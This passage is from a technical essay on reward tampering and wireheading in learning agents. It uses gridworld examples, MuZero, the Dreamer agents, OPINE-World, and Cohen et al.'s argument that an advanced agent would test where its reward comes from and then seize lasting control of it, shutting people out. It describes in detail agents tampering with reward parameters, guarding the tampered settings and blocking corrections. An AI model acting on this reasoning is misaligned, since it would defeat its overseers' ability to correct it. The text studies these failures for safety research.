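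Even a bound that holds may not be enough for an agent that learns by trial and error. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also received up to 0.75 points per episode for relieving artificial needs. In some runs they had an action that reset the needs directly, a form of input tampering. On each of the 200 layouts checked, at least one plan that completed the task scored more than 0.75, so an ideal planner would not have abandoned the task.

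The trained agents did much worse. They learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in only 2 of 80 with it. When they had the reset action, their behaviour stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the better plan. With a penalty of 0.1 points per reset, they learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

These were standard agents, so the experiment does not test the λ threshold directly. It does show a limit of such thresholds, which describe an agent that reliably finds the highest-scoring plan. A learning agent may fail at the task even when honest work scores best.

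### When the model freezes part of the task

The model can also draw the boundary too widely. Suppose it treats the number of diamonds in the goal area as part of the reward function. The agent then holds this number at its current value, 0, in every future it scores. The honest plan of pushing the diamond in therefore scores 0, the same as standing still.

If the model freezes the number of rocks as well, all plans get the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a value function trivial. Under the paper's definition, a model with a trivial value function is never exploitable, because it ranks no policy above another and so cannot reverse a ranking. The agent is harmless in this narrow sense, but it has no reason to work.

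A TI-considering agent has no reason to guard the diamond count either, even though its model includes the count in the reward function. Everitt and colleagues specify that such an agent needs to preserve its reward function only to the extent that its later choices depend on it. A different frozen count would add the same constant to the value of every later plan, so the agent would still make the same choice.

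This error only makes the agent less useful, as long as it is the only error. But a very small incentive can sway an agent that is indifferent between plans. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system whose reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect from continuing. The faulty system lets people switch it off if avoiding the shutdown button would slightly lower its expected reward, but it avoids the button if doing so would bring a slight gain, perhaps because the button's parts have another use.

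The same can happen on the board. Suppose the model freezes the diamond count at 0 and also takes a share λ of the rock's weight from the live tile. Pushing in a rock after tampering now scores λ(1 + K) − 1 per step, while the honest plan scores 0, so tampering scores higher when λ exceeds 1/(1 + K). The threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.5 for K = 1 and from 0.013 to 0.01 for K = 99, because freezing the diamond count removes the score the honest plan would otherwise have earned.

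### When the user counts as part of the reward function

The user can change the tiles, so a model might include the user in the reward function. The consequences depend on how the agent handles time-inconsistency.

A TI-ignoring agent predicts only what it regards as the state and holds the rest fixed, so it would plan as if the user stayed as they are now. Suppose the reward function also takes off five points if the user falls over. On one route, the agent knocks the user over but gets the diamond in a step sooner, earning nine points instead of eight before the penalty. With a correct model, the agent would value this route at 9 − 5 = 4 points. The mistaken model always predicts that the user stays standing, so the agent values the route at 9 points and takes it, even though it has no motive to harm the user.

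*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) analyses this trade-off. The paper divides the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, which designers do not want the agent to use as a means to its goal. The agent scores plans as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part. Current-reward-function planning is a special case in which the delicate part is the reward function and the agent holds it at its present value when scoring plans.

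Freezing can protect people from deliberate harm. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. An agent that freezes the person's position takes the long way round and earns 1 point, because it plans as if the person would stay on the short path even when pushed.

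This method is safe only if the frozen part is stable, meaning that the agent's ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the system's incentive to change users' preferences slowed the change but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A reward program on an isolated computer may be stable in this sense, but a user standing on the agent's shortest route is not.

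A TI-considering agent does predict changes to what it regards as its reward function, because they affect its later actions. If its model includes the user's opinions in the reward function, it treats a change in those opinions as a change in its own future goal. Suppose the user is about to read a report that would persuade them to want rocks. With a correct boundary, this matters to the agent only if the user might then change the tiles, but with the mistaken boundary, the agent has a reason to keep the report from the user even if they can't reach the tiles. The agent may still neglect the user's safety, because it scores plans with the frozen user, and knocking the real user over doesn't lower a plan's score unless the fall would alter the agent's later choices.

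### When the model picks the wrong copy

Computers often hold several copies of the same data. Suppose the board has a working pair of tiles, which the reward program reads and the user corrects, and a backup pair with the same numbers. The model wrongly identifies the backup pair as the working pair. The effects depend on where the agent uses this belief.

The agent may have query access to R̄, the function that scores full states, and hold the backup fixed instead of the working pair. R̄ then still uses the predicted values of the working pair, so tampering scores 6(1 + K), as it does for a standard agent. This is the λ example with λ = 1, and both kinds of agent tamper.

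Alternatively, the agent may have its own formula and take the parameters from the backup. As long as the backup pair matches the working pair, the agent correctly scores honest work at 8 and tampering at 0. But if the working pair is wrong and the user corrects it, the agent keeps planning with the old numbers. In the original gridworld, the TI-ignoring agent ended up gathering diamonds only because it read the corrected tiles. With this error, it would gather rocks throughout. A TI-considering agent would also ignore the correction, and would have a reason to guard the backup.

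The mistake may also affect only the agent's predictions about itself. Suppose its planning code reads the working pair, but its model predicts that the backup will guide its later actions. A TI-ignoring agent does not make such predictions, so the mistake does not affect it. A TI-considering agent protects the backup and neglects the working pair. If a three-step detour would keep the backup safe, the agent might give up three of its eight points for no benefit, then walk across a working tile and reverse its own goal. It also has no reason to stop the user from correcting the working pair.

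Two copies with the same numbers behave alike until someone changes one of them, so a model can confuse them and still predict almost everything correctly. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) examine a similar problem with shutdown in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, asking whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. They prove that, for agents that plan almost optimally and do not "play dead", sufficiently small changes to the environment delay shutdown by less than one step on average.

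An agent plays dead when it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. A measure of overall similarity between a model and the world can therefore miss the distinction that safety depends on, which is whether the agent can leave the state.

### Which errors endanger safety

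If an error in the boundary removes the agent's reasons to act without giving it new ones, it only makes the agent less useful. The error is dangerous if it gives the agent a reason to interfere with the tiles or the user, hides damage that a plan would cause, or stops corrections from reaching the agent.

| Error in the model | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
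| Takes part of the rock's weight from the live tile | tampers above the threshold, then guards the new setting | tampers above the threshold, but does not guard the new setting | safety |
| Freezes the diamond count | does no useful work | does no useful work | usefulness, if there is no other error |
| Includes the user in the reward function | protects the user's opinions, neglects their safety | neglects both | safety |
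| Holds the backup fixed while the program reads the working tiles | tampers as a standard agent would | tampers as a standard agent would | safety |
| Takes the parameters from the backup | guards the backup, misses corrections | guards neither pair, misses corrections | safety, if the working tiles need correcting |
| Expects the backup to guide later actions | guards the backup, neglects the working tiles | behaves as with a correct model | safety through accidents, and usefulness through wasted steps |

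## Agents that learn a reward predictor along with their world model

An agent that learns its world model from experience usually learns to predict reward from experience too. It fits a function, the reward predictor, to a record of what it observed, what it did and how much reward it received. This record is all it has to learn from, since it has no copy of the reward program and no labels on the tiles. The reward predictor then supplies the reward for each step of an imagined future.

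### MuZero and the Dreamer agents

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), plays games without knowing their rules in advance. It turns its past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A learned function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward for that step. MuZero applies this function repeatedly to search through sequences of moves. It learns to predict rewards by training on the rewards received from the game.

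MuZero's hidden state only has to predict rewards, the total reward still to come, and the move that the search would choose, so it does not have to describe the game. With such states, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on 57 Atari video games.

The Dreamer agents' models retain more information about the world. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. The agent is trained to compress its observations into a model state from which it can reconstruct them, and a small network predicts the reward from that state. Starting from remembered situations, the agent imagines up to 16 steps ahead and adds up the predicted rewards, while another network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come later. A third network, the actor, learns to choose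 the actions that lead to the highest totals. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without searching, so the imagined totals affect behaviour only through training.

DreamerV3 trains all its networks while it acts, using a growing store of its own experience. Its reward predictor can represent rewards of up to about 485 million, so its design would not stop it from learning that a tampered parameter yields a very large reward K.

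Dreamer 4 learns without acting in the environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play of the video game Minecraft. The world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The researchers then used events logged in the recordings to mark when players completed any of 20 tasks, and trained the reward predictor to reproduce these marks. In the final phase, the agent practised inside the world model, and the researchers trained only the parts that choose actions and estimate value. The reward predictor therefore stayed fixed while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. In 1,000 hour-long test games, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%, which no agent had done before from recordings alone.

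Dreamer 4's designers built one boundary into the network by hand. The part that receives the current task takes input from the world model, but the world model takes no input from that part, so its predictions depend on the agent's actions and never directly on the task. This resembles the assumption of Everitt and colleagues that a reward function is private and affects the world only through the agent's actions. But the boundary only keeps the choice of task out of the world model. It doesn't give the reward predictor any information about which things in the world might themselves be part of a reward function.

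### OPINE-World, where the reward is a separate program

It is hard to see what a neural network has learned about reward. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) instead has a language model write the world model as Python code. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games in which the player sees only coloured pixels and rewards and must work out both the rules and the goal. Later levels can add new objects and rules.

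One program turns the pixels into a list of objects. A transition program predicts how an action will change the objects, and a reward program predicts the reward from the action and the objects before and after it. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions with a positive predicted reward. In one game, the player clicks on squares to change their colours, and the reward program returns 1 if every square has its required colour and 0 otherwise.

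The system checks the code against everything it has recorded. Let s_i be the objects at step i, a_i the action and r_i the reward. The transition program T and the reward program R must satisfy

T(s_i, a_i) = s_{i+1} and R(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) = r_i

for every recorded step, where the first comparison covers selected features of the objects. If a prediction fails, the language model has to repair the code. The system also keeps notes in plain language about ideas it cannot yet turn into code, and it counts how each type of object has responded to each action. These counts direct it towards actions whose effects are still unclear.

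With Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4% on the benchmark's measure of efficiency relative to humans. Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5%, and the best of the other systems in the comparison scored 63.7%. Without the counts, OPINE-World scored 58.2% and completed 12 games. Its largest losses came in games where it never discovered a rule it needed. Courtis and colleagues excluded systems built on much stronger language models from the comparison, and one of those systems had reached 85.1% by July 2026.

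Separating the program that predicts the next state from the program that predicts the reward does not give a current-reward-function agent the boundary it needs, because the reward program may read any object on the board. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, those objects include the parameter tiles. A program that computes R̄, the reward for the full state including the tiles, would pass the replay check.

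### A current predictor of a changing signal

Like current-reward-function agents, all these agents score imagined futures with their current reward predictor, so altering that predictor would not raise a plan's score. DreamerV3 also imagines its current actor choosing all later actions. Its model does not predict how further training will change the actor, so it resembles a TI-ignoring agent in this respect.

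A current-reward-function agent scores every future state with its present setting, Θ_k, but a learned reward predictor is trained to match the reward signal, R(S_t; Θ_t), which uses the setting at time t. If the setting changes in the data and the model's inputs show the change, the most accurate predictor takes it into account. Such a predictor is not state-based, so Everitt and colleagues' Claim 3 does not cover an agent that plans with it.

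On the invented board whose tiles start at the intended setting, with K = 1, a predictor that had learned to count diamonds minus rocks would score the honest plan 8 and the tampering plan 0, as with a correct boundary. If the agent then walked across the rock tile by accident while a diamond and a rock were in the goal area, its reward would rise from 0 to 2. DreamerV3 would store this experience and train on it. After enough training, the predictor would value a rock at +1 whenever the tile showed +1. The tampering plan would then score 12, and the agent would have a reason to step on the tile deliberately.

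A neural network might need many examples to learn this, but OPINE-World would need only one. Its record would contain a reward of 2 where "diamonds minus rocks" predicts 0, so the old reward program would fail the replay check. This strict check helps the system learn a new game from little experience, and it would also help the system learn quickly that tampering increases reward.

If researchers had frozen the predictor before the accident, as in Dreamer 4, the agent would still value rocks at −1. The next table compares both cases with a TI-ignoring agent that has a correct boundary.

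| Agent | Value of a rock after the accident | After someone resets the tile to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| TI-ignoring, with a correct boundary | +1 | −1, and no reason to change the tile |
| Frozen predictor that counts diamonds minus rocks | −1 | −1, and no reason to change the tile |
| Predictor that keeps training | +1, once it has learned from the new rewards | −1 for now, but a reason to change the tile again |

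A frozen predictor ignores legitimate changes as well as accidental ones. If the designers decide that they want rocks after all and change the tile, the predictor will still value rocks at −1. Its errors also remain while the agent learns to maximise the predictor's output. Dreamer 4 limits this danger by starting its imagined futures from recorded situations and keeping the agent's behaviour close to what it learned from the human players.

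Tampered rewards can mislead a predictor even if the model cannot see the tile. In that case, DreamerV3's predictor learns an average of the rewards from before and after tampering. If a share p of its records of "one diamond and one rock" come from after tampering, it predicts a reward of p(1 + K) for that combination. With K = 99, this exceeds the 1 point for a single diamond when p is above 1%. The agent would then push in rocks without touching the tile, and the zero rewards it received would gradually lower the estimate.

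### Two formulas that fit the same record

Freezing helped in this example because the predictor had already learned to count diamonds minus rocks, but ordinary training may not ensure this. Let d and r be the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area, and let θ be the number on the rock tile. Suppose θ was −1 in every training record, and compare two possible predictors:

f = d − r

g = d + θr.

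In every record, g = d + (−1)r = d − r, which is f, so the two predictors have the same error on the training data and on any test data from boards where the tile shows −1. After the tile changes to +1, f is still d − r but g becomes d + r, so f assigns −1 to a rock and g assigns +1.

Blends of the two fit equally well. In the earlier example where the boundary runs through the rock parameter, a share λ of the rock's weight came from the tile. While the tile shows −1, the rock's weight is −1 for every λ, but for K = 1 the agent tampered once λ exceeded 0.67.

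A perfect fit to the record therefore does not show which side of that threshold a predictor is on. An agent whose frozen predictor had learned g would have a reason to tamper from the start, even though its training data contained no tampering.

OPINE-World's replay check has the same limit, and Courtis and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee for states the agent has not visited. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, relates the limit to a standard result in causal inference that passive observation does not determine what would happen under other actions unless the modeller adds assumptions or interventions.

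OPINE-World's exploration could supply the intervention, since it seeks out objects whose effects it has not tested, such as a tile that nobody has stepped on. But stepping on the tile is itself tampering. Once the tile shows +1, the reward signal is d + r by the rules of the board, so rewards from the board can count against f or leave f and g tied, but they cannot count against g.

The designers could add records in which the tile shows +1 and the reward label is still d − r. This would be possible in a system like Dreamer 4, where researchers supply the reward labels, but they would have to know what the tile does. Without such records, the choice between f and g depends on what else the learning method favours, such as simpler explanations.

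### When the model merges two states

The world model sometimes discards the information needed to distinguish tampering from doing the task as intended. Kim places MuZero among the models that keep only the information relevant to predicting reward and value. Training such a model doesn't require it to distinguish two situations that will always yield the same reward.

Suppose the board has several diamonds. Board A has two diamonds in the goal area and the rock tile set to −1, so the agent receives a reward of 2. Board B has one diamond and one rock in the goal area, and the agent has changed the rock tile to +1, so it also receives 1 + 1 = 2. The intended reward is 2 for A and 0 for B.

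Let φ be the function that turns a board into a hidden state, and suppose φ(A) = φ(B) = z. Any reward function whose input is the hidden state must return the same number for both boards, and that number must differ from the intended reward by at least 1 on one of them. Freezing the predictor doesn't help, and neither does query access to a correct program for counting diamonds and rocks, because z no longer contains the counts, so the designers would have to train a new φ.

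The model can merge A and B without worsening its reward predictions only if every possible sequence of later actions leads to the same rewards from both. Some later events would reveal the difference between A and B.

| Next event | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 | 2 |
| Another diamond enters the goal area | 3 | 3 |
| Another rock enters the goal area | 1 | 3 |
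| The agent steps on the rock tile | 2 | 0 |
| The user restores the intended setting | 2 | 0 |

If any of the last three events can still happen, a model must distinguish the two boards to predict rewards accurately for all sequences of actions. If no rocks remain outside the goal area and neither the agent nor the user can reach the tiles any more, the model can merge the boards without losing accuracy. An agent that tampered and then permanently locked the user out would therefore rule out one of the events that require the model to distinguish the boards.

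Actual training constrains the model less than this condition suggests. MuZero learns from the actions it actually took, and it trains its model on sequences of only five steps, with an estimate of the total reward after that. If the agent always stops moving once the goal area gives a reward of 2, its experience may never show that A and B differ. The merger is still only a possibility, because MuZero's hidden state can keep distinctions it does not need.

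In the Dreamer agents, reconstruction makes this merger less likely, because a diamond and a rock look different. It does not help if the tampering changes something the agent never observes, such as a number in a remote computer's memory.

Kim argues that a latent state is better when it keeps what its role requires and discards what interferes with that role, not when it keeps the most information. Merging A and B is good compression for an agent that maximises the reward signal, but an agent that must judge the future by a fixed reward function needs to know the number of rocks even when that number no longer affects the signal.

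### Does such an agent have access to its reward function?

Demski and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, debated this question online. Byrnes had described a possible future agent with a world model, a planner and a value function that rates whatever the world model can represent. All three keep learning after deployment, with rewards correcting the value function.

Demski argued that an agent with access to the reward function could imagine long futures and add up the rewards in them, without a separate value function. Byrnes replied that the agent would have only a model of the reward function, because reward might depend on things the agent can only predict, such as whether a human will be pleased with the result.

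Demski answered that he was recommending a design, not predicting what people would build. He thought the agent should be able to run the reward calculation directly, for the same reasons that favour observation-utility maximisers. He wrote that learning the reward function "is asking for trouble", although he thought the same of writing it by hand.

Byrnes then argued that his agent was still close to Demski's preferred kind. It chooses plans with its current value function, which serves as a utility function, while the reward function revises the value function from outside after good or bad results. The agent might come to want high reward for its own sake but need not, just as some people are hedonists and others are not. Demski found this reasonable but called the situation "a big mess", because it is hard to see what evidence would rule out the wireheading hypothesis. He also suggested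 that a value function should never be catastrophically wrong, even if its predictions are good on average.

The gridworld supports Byrnes's argument as long as the agent values rocks at −1 and has never received a reward from tampering. After accidental tampering, the editor might raise the value of rocks, of stepping on the tile, or of both, depending on how it assigns credit. An editor that traced the reward accurately would give the agent a reason to tamper.

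Demski's concern about evidence applies even before an accident, since no reward from the board can be evidence against g. He said he would hesitate to make rewards the only kind of feedback. If a user looked at board B and told the agent that it was worth 0, the agent would gain evidence the reward signal cannot provide, as long as the agent's model still distinguished B from A.

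## A number on a display: when the data fit two accounts of what is rewarded

In an untampered gridworld, a predictor that counts diamonds minus rocks and one that reads the rock tile predict the same rewards, so the reward data cannot distinguish them. In "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue more generally that a sufficiently capable agent would notice this kind of ambiguity, run an experiment to resolve it, and then try to take control of whatever delivers its reward. Cohen explains the argument step by step in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

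The thought experiment assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. A magic box correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions change the reward.

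Let b_t be the number on the box at step t and c_t the number the camera records. Cohen calls the hypothesis that reward equals b_t the distal model, and the hypothesis that it equals c_t the proximal model. The names come from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind: why is a perception about a distant tree rather than the light reaching the eye?

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, b_t = c_t at every step and both models fit the whole record. By Bayes' rule, more data of the same kind leaves the odds between the two models unchanged. Other models fit too, such as one in which reward is the number in the wire behind the camera. An agent convinced of the distal model would try to improve the world, since by assumption the box reports correctly.

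### The six assumptions

| The paper assumes that | What this contributes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| the agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of reward, at least as well as people do | the agent thinks of both models | narrow tasks that need no reasoning about the goal |
| it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | it has a reason to find out which model is right | agents built to be pessimistic |
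| it does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model | the proximal model stays in play although no data favour it | chess programs |
| experiments cost little | finding out is worth the trouble | short-sighted agents |
| its possible actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward | there is something for the agent to find | agents sealed in with their operator |
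| a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it can win | people fail to stop it | agents hardly more capable than people |

Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to guess in the first few rounds what earns reward in each game, test its guesses, and use the remaining rounds to exploit what it found.

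The assumption about bias matters most for the boundary of the reward function, because the record fits both models and the agent's choice between them depends on its prior. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model with a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a reward that depends on what the computer registers. A rational agent would take the simple model for granted. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the proximal model with little added complexity, so a more detailed world model makes the ambiguity worse.

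### From ambiguity to experiment

An invented example shows when an experiment is worthwhile. Suppose honest work keeps the number on the box at 0.6. The agent could instead permanently hold a sheet of paper reading "1" in front of the camera and neglect its work, and the number on the box would fall to 0.5. It could also spend one step testing what happens to its reward when the paper and the box show different numbers. At worst, it would receive no reward in that step.

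Let n be the number of steps left and p the agent's credence in the proximal model. Honest work is worth 0.6n. If the agent tests first and then acts on the result, it expects

(n − 1) · (p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.6) = (n − 1)(0.6 + 0.4p),

which is the higher score when p > 1.5/(n − 1).

| Steps left | Credence above which the agent tests |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 101 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0000015 |

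The reward here can never exceed 1, unlike the tampered reward K in the rock example, but a long future has the same effect as a large K. The cap helps only to the extent that honest work already comes close to it. If honest work kept the box at 0.99, the threshold for 1,001 steps would rise from 0.0015 to about 0.1.

Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. This agent shouldn't run a test. With the numbers above, a test at those odds would be worthwhile only if the agent had about 1.5 billion steps ahead of it.

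The agent can easily run the experiment by putting a sheet with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then follows the number on the sheet, which falsifies the distal model. The agent is correct to reject that model, because its reward signal does come through the camera.

### From experiment to control

The agent now tries to maximise the number the camera sees. Crude tampering would work badly, because people would notice and switch the agent off. According to Cohen, the best plan under the proximal model is to make sure that nobody can ever interfere, and this effort has no natural stopping point. An agent that can raise its chance of a million years of maximal reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% will do so, and might, for example, build a defence against comets. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a notice about the paper,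 describes the result as a competition for energy that leaves people none for growing food.

These last steps depend on the two assumptions about what the agent can do and whom it can beat. Without them, it still follows that the agent would cover the camera if it could get away with it.

A short horizon weakens the argument at an earlier step, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cohen would worry less about an agent that maximises reward over the next hour, though he points out that it might break the clock in an hour and a half and so extend its hour.

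### Telling the agent which number counts

The interviewers ask whether designers could stage the sheet-of-paper trick during training and tell the agent that this is not its real reward. Suppose they do so by pressing a button. Cohen replies that the distal model is unaffected, while the proximal model becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". This proximal model still fits the data but is a little more complicated. Cohen would like to see research on whether many such interventions could make it so complicated that the agent never considers it.

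Designers could also type in the box's true number while the paper covers the camera. The model that rewards what the camera sees would then fail, because the camera would record a 1 while the reward was 0.6. But a model that takes the reward to be whatever number enters the agent's computer would fit both the ordinary records and the staged ones, so the data still wouldn't show whether the reward is the number on the box or the number entering the computer.

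Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a goal from human behaviour and then pursues it, has a version of the same problem. From recorded human actions, the agent could infer that people chose them for their good effects. But the actions also reliably caused a record of human-like actions to enter the agent's machine, so the agent could infer that this was their purpose. It would then seize the machine to keep such records coming. Cohen thinks an agent might find this second explanation less plausible from the start than the camera model.

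One of his remedies changes how the agent acts while both models remain possible. His pessimistic agent keeps a set of plausible models, scores each plan by the model that predicts the worst result, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. In the invented example, covering the camera is worth 0.5 per step in the worst case, and testing the two models wastes a step if the distal one is right, so the agent keeps working and leaves the camera uncovered. This lasts only while the distal model stays in the set. If a sheet of paper fell in front of the camera by accident and the reward followed what the camera saw, the agent would have to drop the distal model.

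### A bridge, or what people labelled a bridge

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski describes a related ambiguity in labelled examples. He imagines teaching a system to build bridges by showing it successful and unsuccessful attempts. If a neural network learns to classify what the system observes, the system can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Trainers can add negative examples with a television in front of the camera, but they can't foresee every such trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

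He then considers model-utility learning. The system learns a world model only by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier learns the goal from that model's states instead of from the observations. The improvement is that the classifier can reject a trick nobody showed it, because the model's state contains a television and no bridge. Trainers can also refit the classifier to the original examples when the world model changes.

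Two hypotheses about the labels nevertheless survive:

- A situation counts if it contains a properly built bridge.
- A situation counts if people recorded it as a training example for this particular system and labelled it positive.

The hypothesis about the record matches every training label by construction, so it always fits the data at least as well as the hypothesis about bridges, and it fits better when trainers make mistakes. If they mislabel 100 of 10,000 situations, the hypothesis about bridges matches only 99% of the labels.

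One of Demski's readers asked whether this was just overfitting, as when a system that has only practised the piano in a green room concludes that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. A trainer can correct that system by moving the piano to a blue room and labelling playing there as positive. The same correction fails against the record hypothesis, because the trainer would need a bridge that is not on record as a positive example, and labelling it positive puts it on record. Extra negative examples also fail, because each goes on record as negative and the hypothesis classifies it correctly. The trainer could refute the hypothesis only by giving one example both labels, since any example with a single label fits it.

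Another reader suggested that, under a closely related hypothesis, the system might learn the category of things that cause a person to include them among the positive examples, and then create stimuli that would hack that person's brain.

In Demski's proposal, human hypothesis evaluation, people judge the system's hypotheses as well as situations, and the system tries to anticipate their judgments when it chooses a hypothesis. He is not sure exactly how this should work. In one version, people classify made-up examples, some set in imaginary worlds where nobody evaluates bridges. Asked whether a bridge in such a world is a bridge, people say yes, but under the record hypothesis the answer is no, because that world contains no labels.

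The same question would help with the magic box. We can ask a person how good a world is in which the box shows 0.6 and the camera records 1. The person can answer 0.6, so nobody has to cover a camera to find out which number is rewarded.

Made-up examples work only if the system applies each hypothesis to the contents of the imagined world. If a hypothesis may also refer to the real world in which someone asked the question, "whatever people say yes to when asked" fits the new answers as well. People must also be able to understand the example, so the system has to translate the states of its learned model into human terms, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own.

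### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to the premise that a trained agent aims at reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task (such as eating pizza) to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward in this way. He describes reward as chiselling patterns of thought into the agent's network, not as a judgment about which outcomes are good. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* agrees that these claims are true and important but would narrow them.

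Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour after reward without using a world model. He has since said the lesson extends beyond them. He also accepts that a system that gets most of its power from explicitly searching for high reward does optimise reward.

Turner raised the objection with Demski directly. He thought that both of Demski's wireheading problems rested on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning, and that designers should ask which sequence of rewards would give an agent good values. He was confident that skilful training on human feedback would produce those values.

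Demski agreed that it is not true by definition that agents seek control of their reward. But he was concerned that an accurate model of the process that delivers the feedback will always predict the feedback at least as well as any other model, so no feedback can count against an agent that has adopted that model as its goal.

Turner answered that even if the evidence fits both accounts, the order in which an agent learns things might matter. If its values form around diamonds before it knows anything about its training, later rewards may leave those values almost unchanged. Demski doubted this, with low confidence, because he suspected that deep networks contain all the hypotheses more or less from the start, so the order matters little. He allowed that this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner thought the argument proved too much, because an AI that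 cared about diamonds, learned about its training and then set its own learning rate to zero would still care about diamonds. He also denied that training selects among an agent's hypotheses about reward.

Demski's argument is stronger for agents with separate reward predictors. Training selects a reward predictor for how well it predicts reward, whatever it does to the agent's motives, and the planner then maximises the predictor's output. Turner's point about timing still applies to a predictor that learns the box account early. If the designers then freeze the predictor, it is never trained on the evidence that would correct it towards the camera account.

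Cohen's answer to Turner avoids the word "reward". An agent in a series of new games must treat some of its observations as evidence about what to aim for, and it can interfere with those observations. Cohen says that "It believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, but the first wording shows that the agent needs an enormous bias to end up that way. He later restated the claim, saying that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival models of which events lead to reinforcement, or fail at certain tasks.

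Readers pressed Cohen on this when he presented the paper in an online post. One described a monk who understands that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. An agent might likewise model the origin of its reward without wanting the reward. The reader added that such an agent might still seize the reward button to protect its existing values. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper reasons make little difference to the analysis once it is trying to maximise reward. He regretted that the assumption about hypotheses did not clearly state that the agent deliberately models where reward comes from.

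That reply doesn't apply to the monk, who is not trying to maximise reward for any reason. Another reader argued that a very competent reward maximiser would tamper with the score and stop playing well, so a player who simply likes the games would beat it. Skill at many games therefore can't show that an agent maximises reward, unless "reward" means the score it would have received without cheating. An agent that maximises reward in that sense has adopted something close to the distal model.

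### What query access settles

Cohen's agent has to infer from a record of rewards what it is maximising. A current-reward-function agent with query access, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, already has its reward function, so it does not need to weigh a distal model of reward against a proximal one, and the sheet-of-paper experiment cannot change its goal.

The function needs an input, however. In the box example, it returns the number it receives, so the reward depends on which number that is. The table uses the earlier figures for one step.

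| Input to the function | Honest work | Covering the camera | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number the camera sees | 0.6 | 1 | covers the camera |
| The number on the box | 0.6 | 0.5 | works honestly |
| A variable that designers take for the box's number but that follows the camera | 0.6 | 1 | covers the camera |

An agent whose reward function reads the camera doesn't need to experiment if its world model correctly predicts what the camera will record. Changing what the camera records is input tampering, which leaves the reward function unchanged, so TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents have the same reason to do it.

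To make the reward function read the number on the box, designers need a variable in the learned world model that represents that number. If they search by comparing the model's variables with past readings, the variables for the box and the camera will match equally well. So query access moves the ambiguity from the reward function to its inputs. Better prediction alone does not resolve it. A second camera might teach the agent that the box and the first camera can disagree, but that would not settle which of the two the function should read.

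The move does have one advantage. Cohen's learner abandons the distal model as soon as it sees its reward match the number on a sheet of paper instead of the number on the display. An agent whose fixed reward function uses the right variable keeps its goal after the same accident, as long as the variable still represents the same thing.

Everitt equates Demski's easy problem of wireheading with reward function tampering and the hard problem with tampering with human feedback, but he finds no place for input tampering in Demski's division. When asked about the delusion box, Demski split that problem into an easy and a hard part too. If the agent's utility depends on its model of the world, and the model represents the box as a source of false observations, the agent gains nothing by entering. The hard part is that nobody can build a perfect model of the world, so designers would need some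 other guarantee that the agent avoids delusion boxes its model does not recognise.

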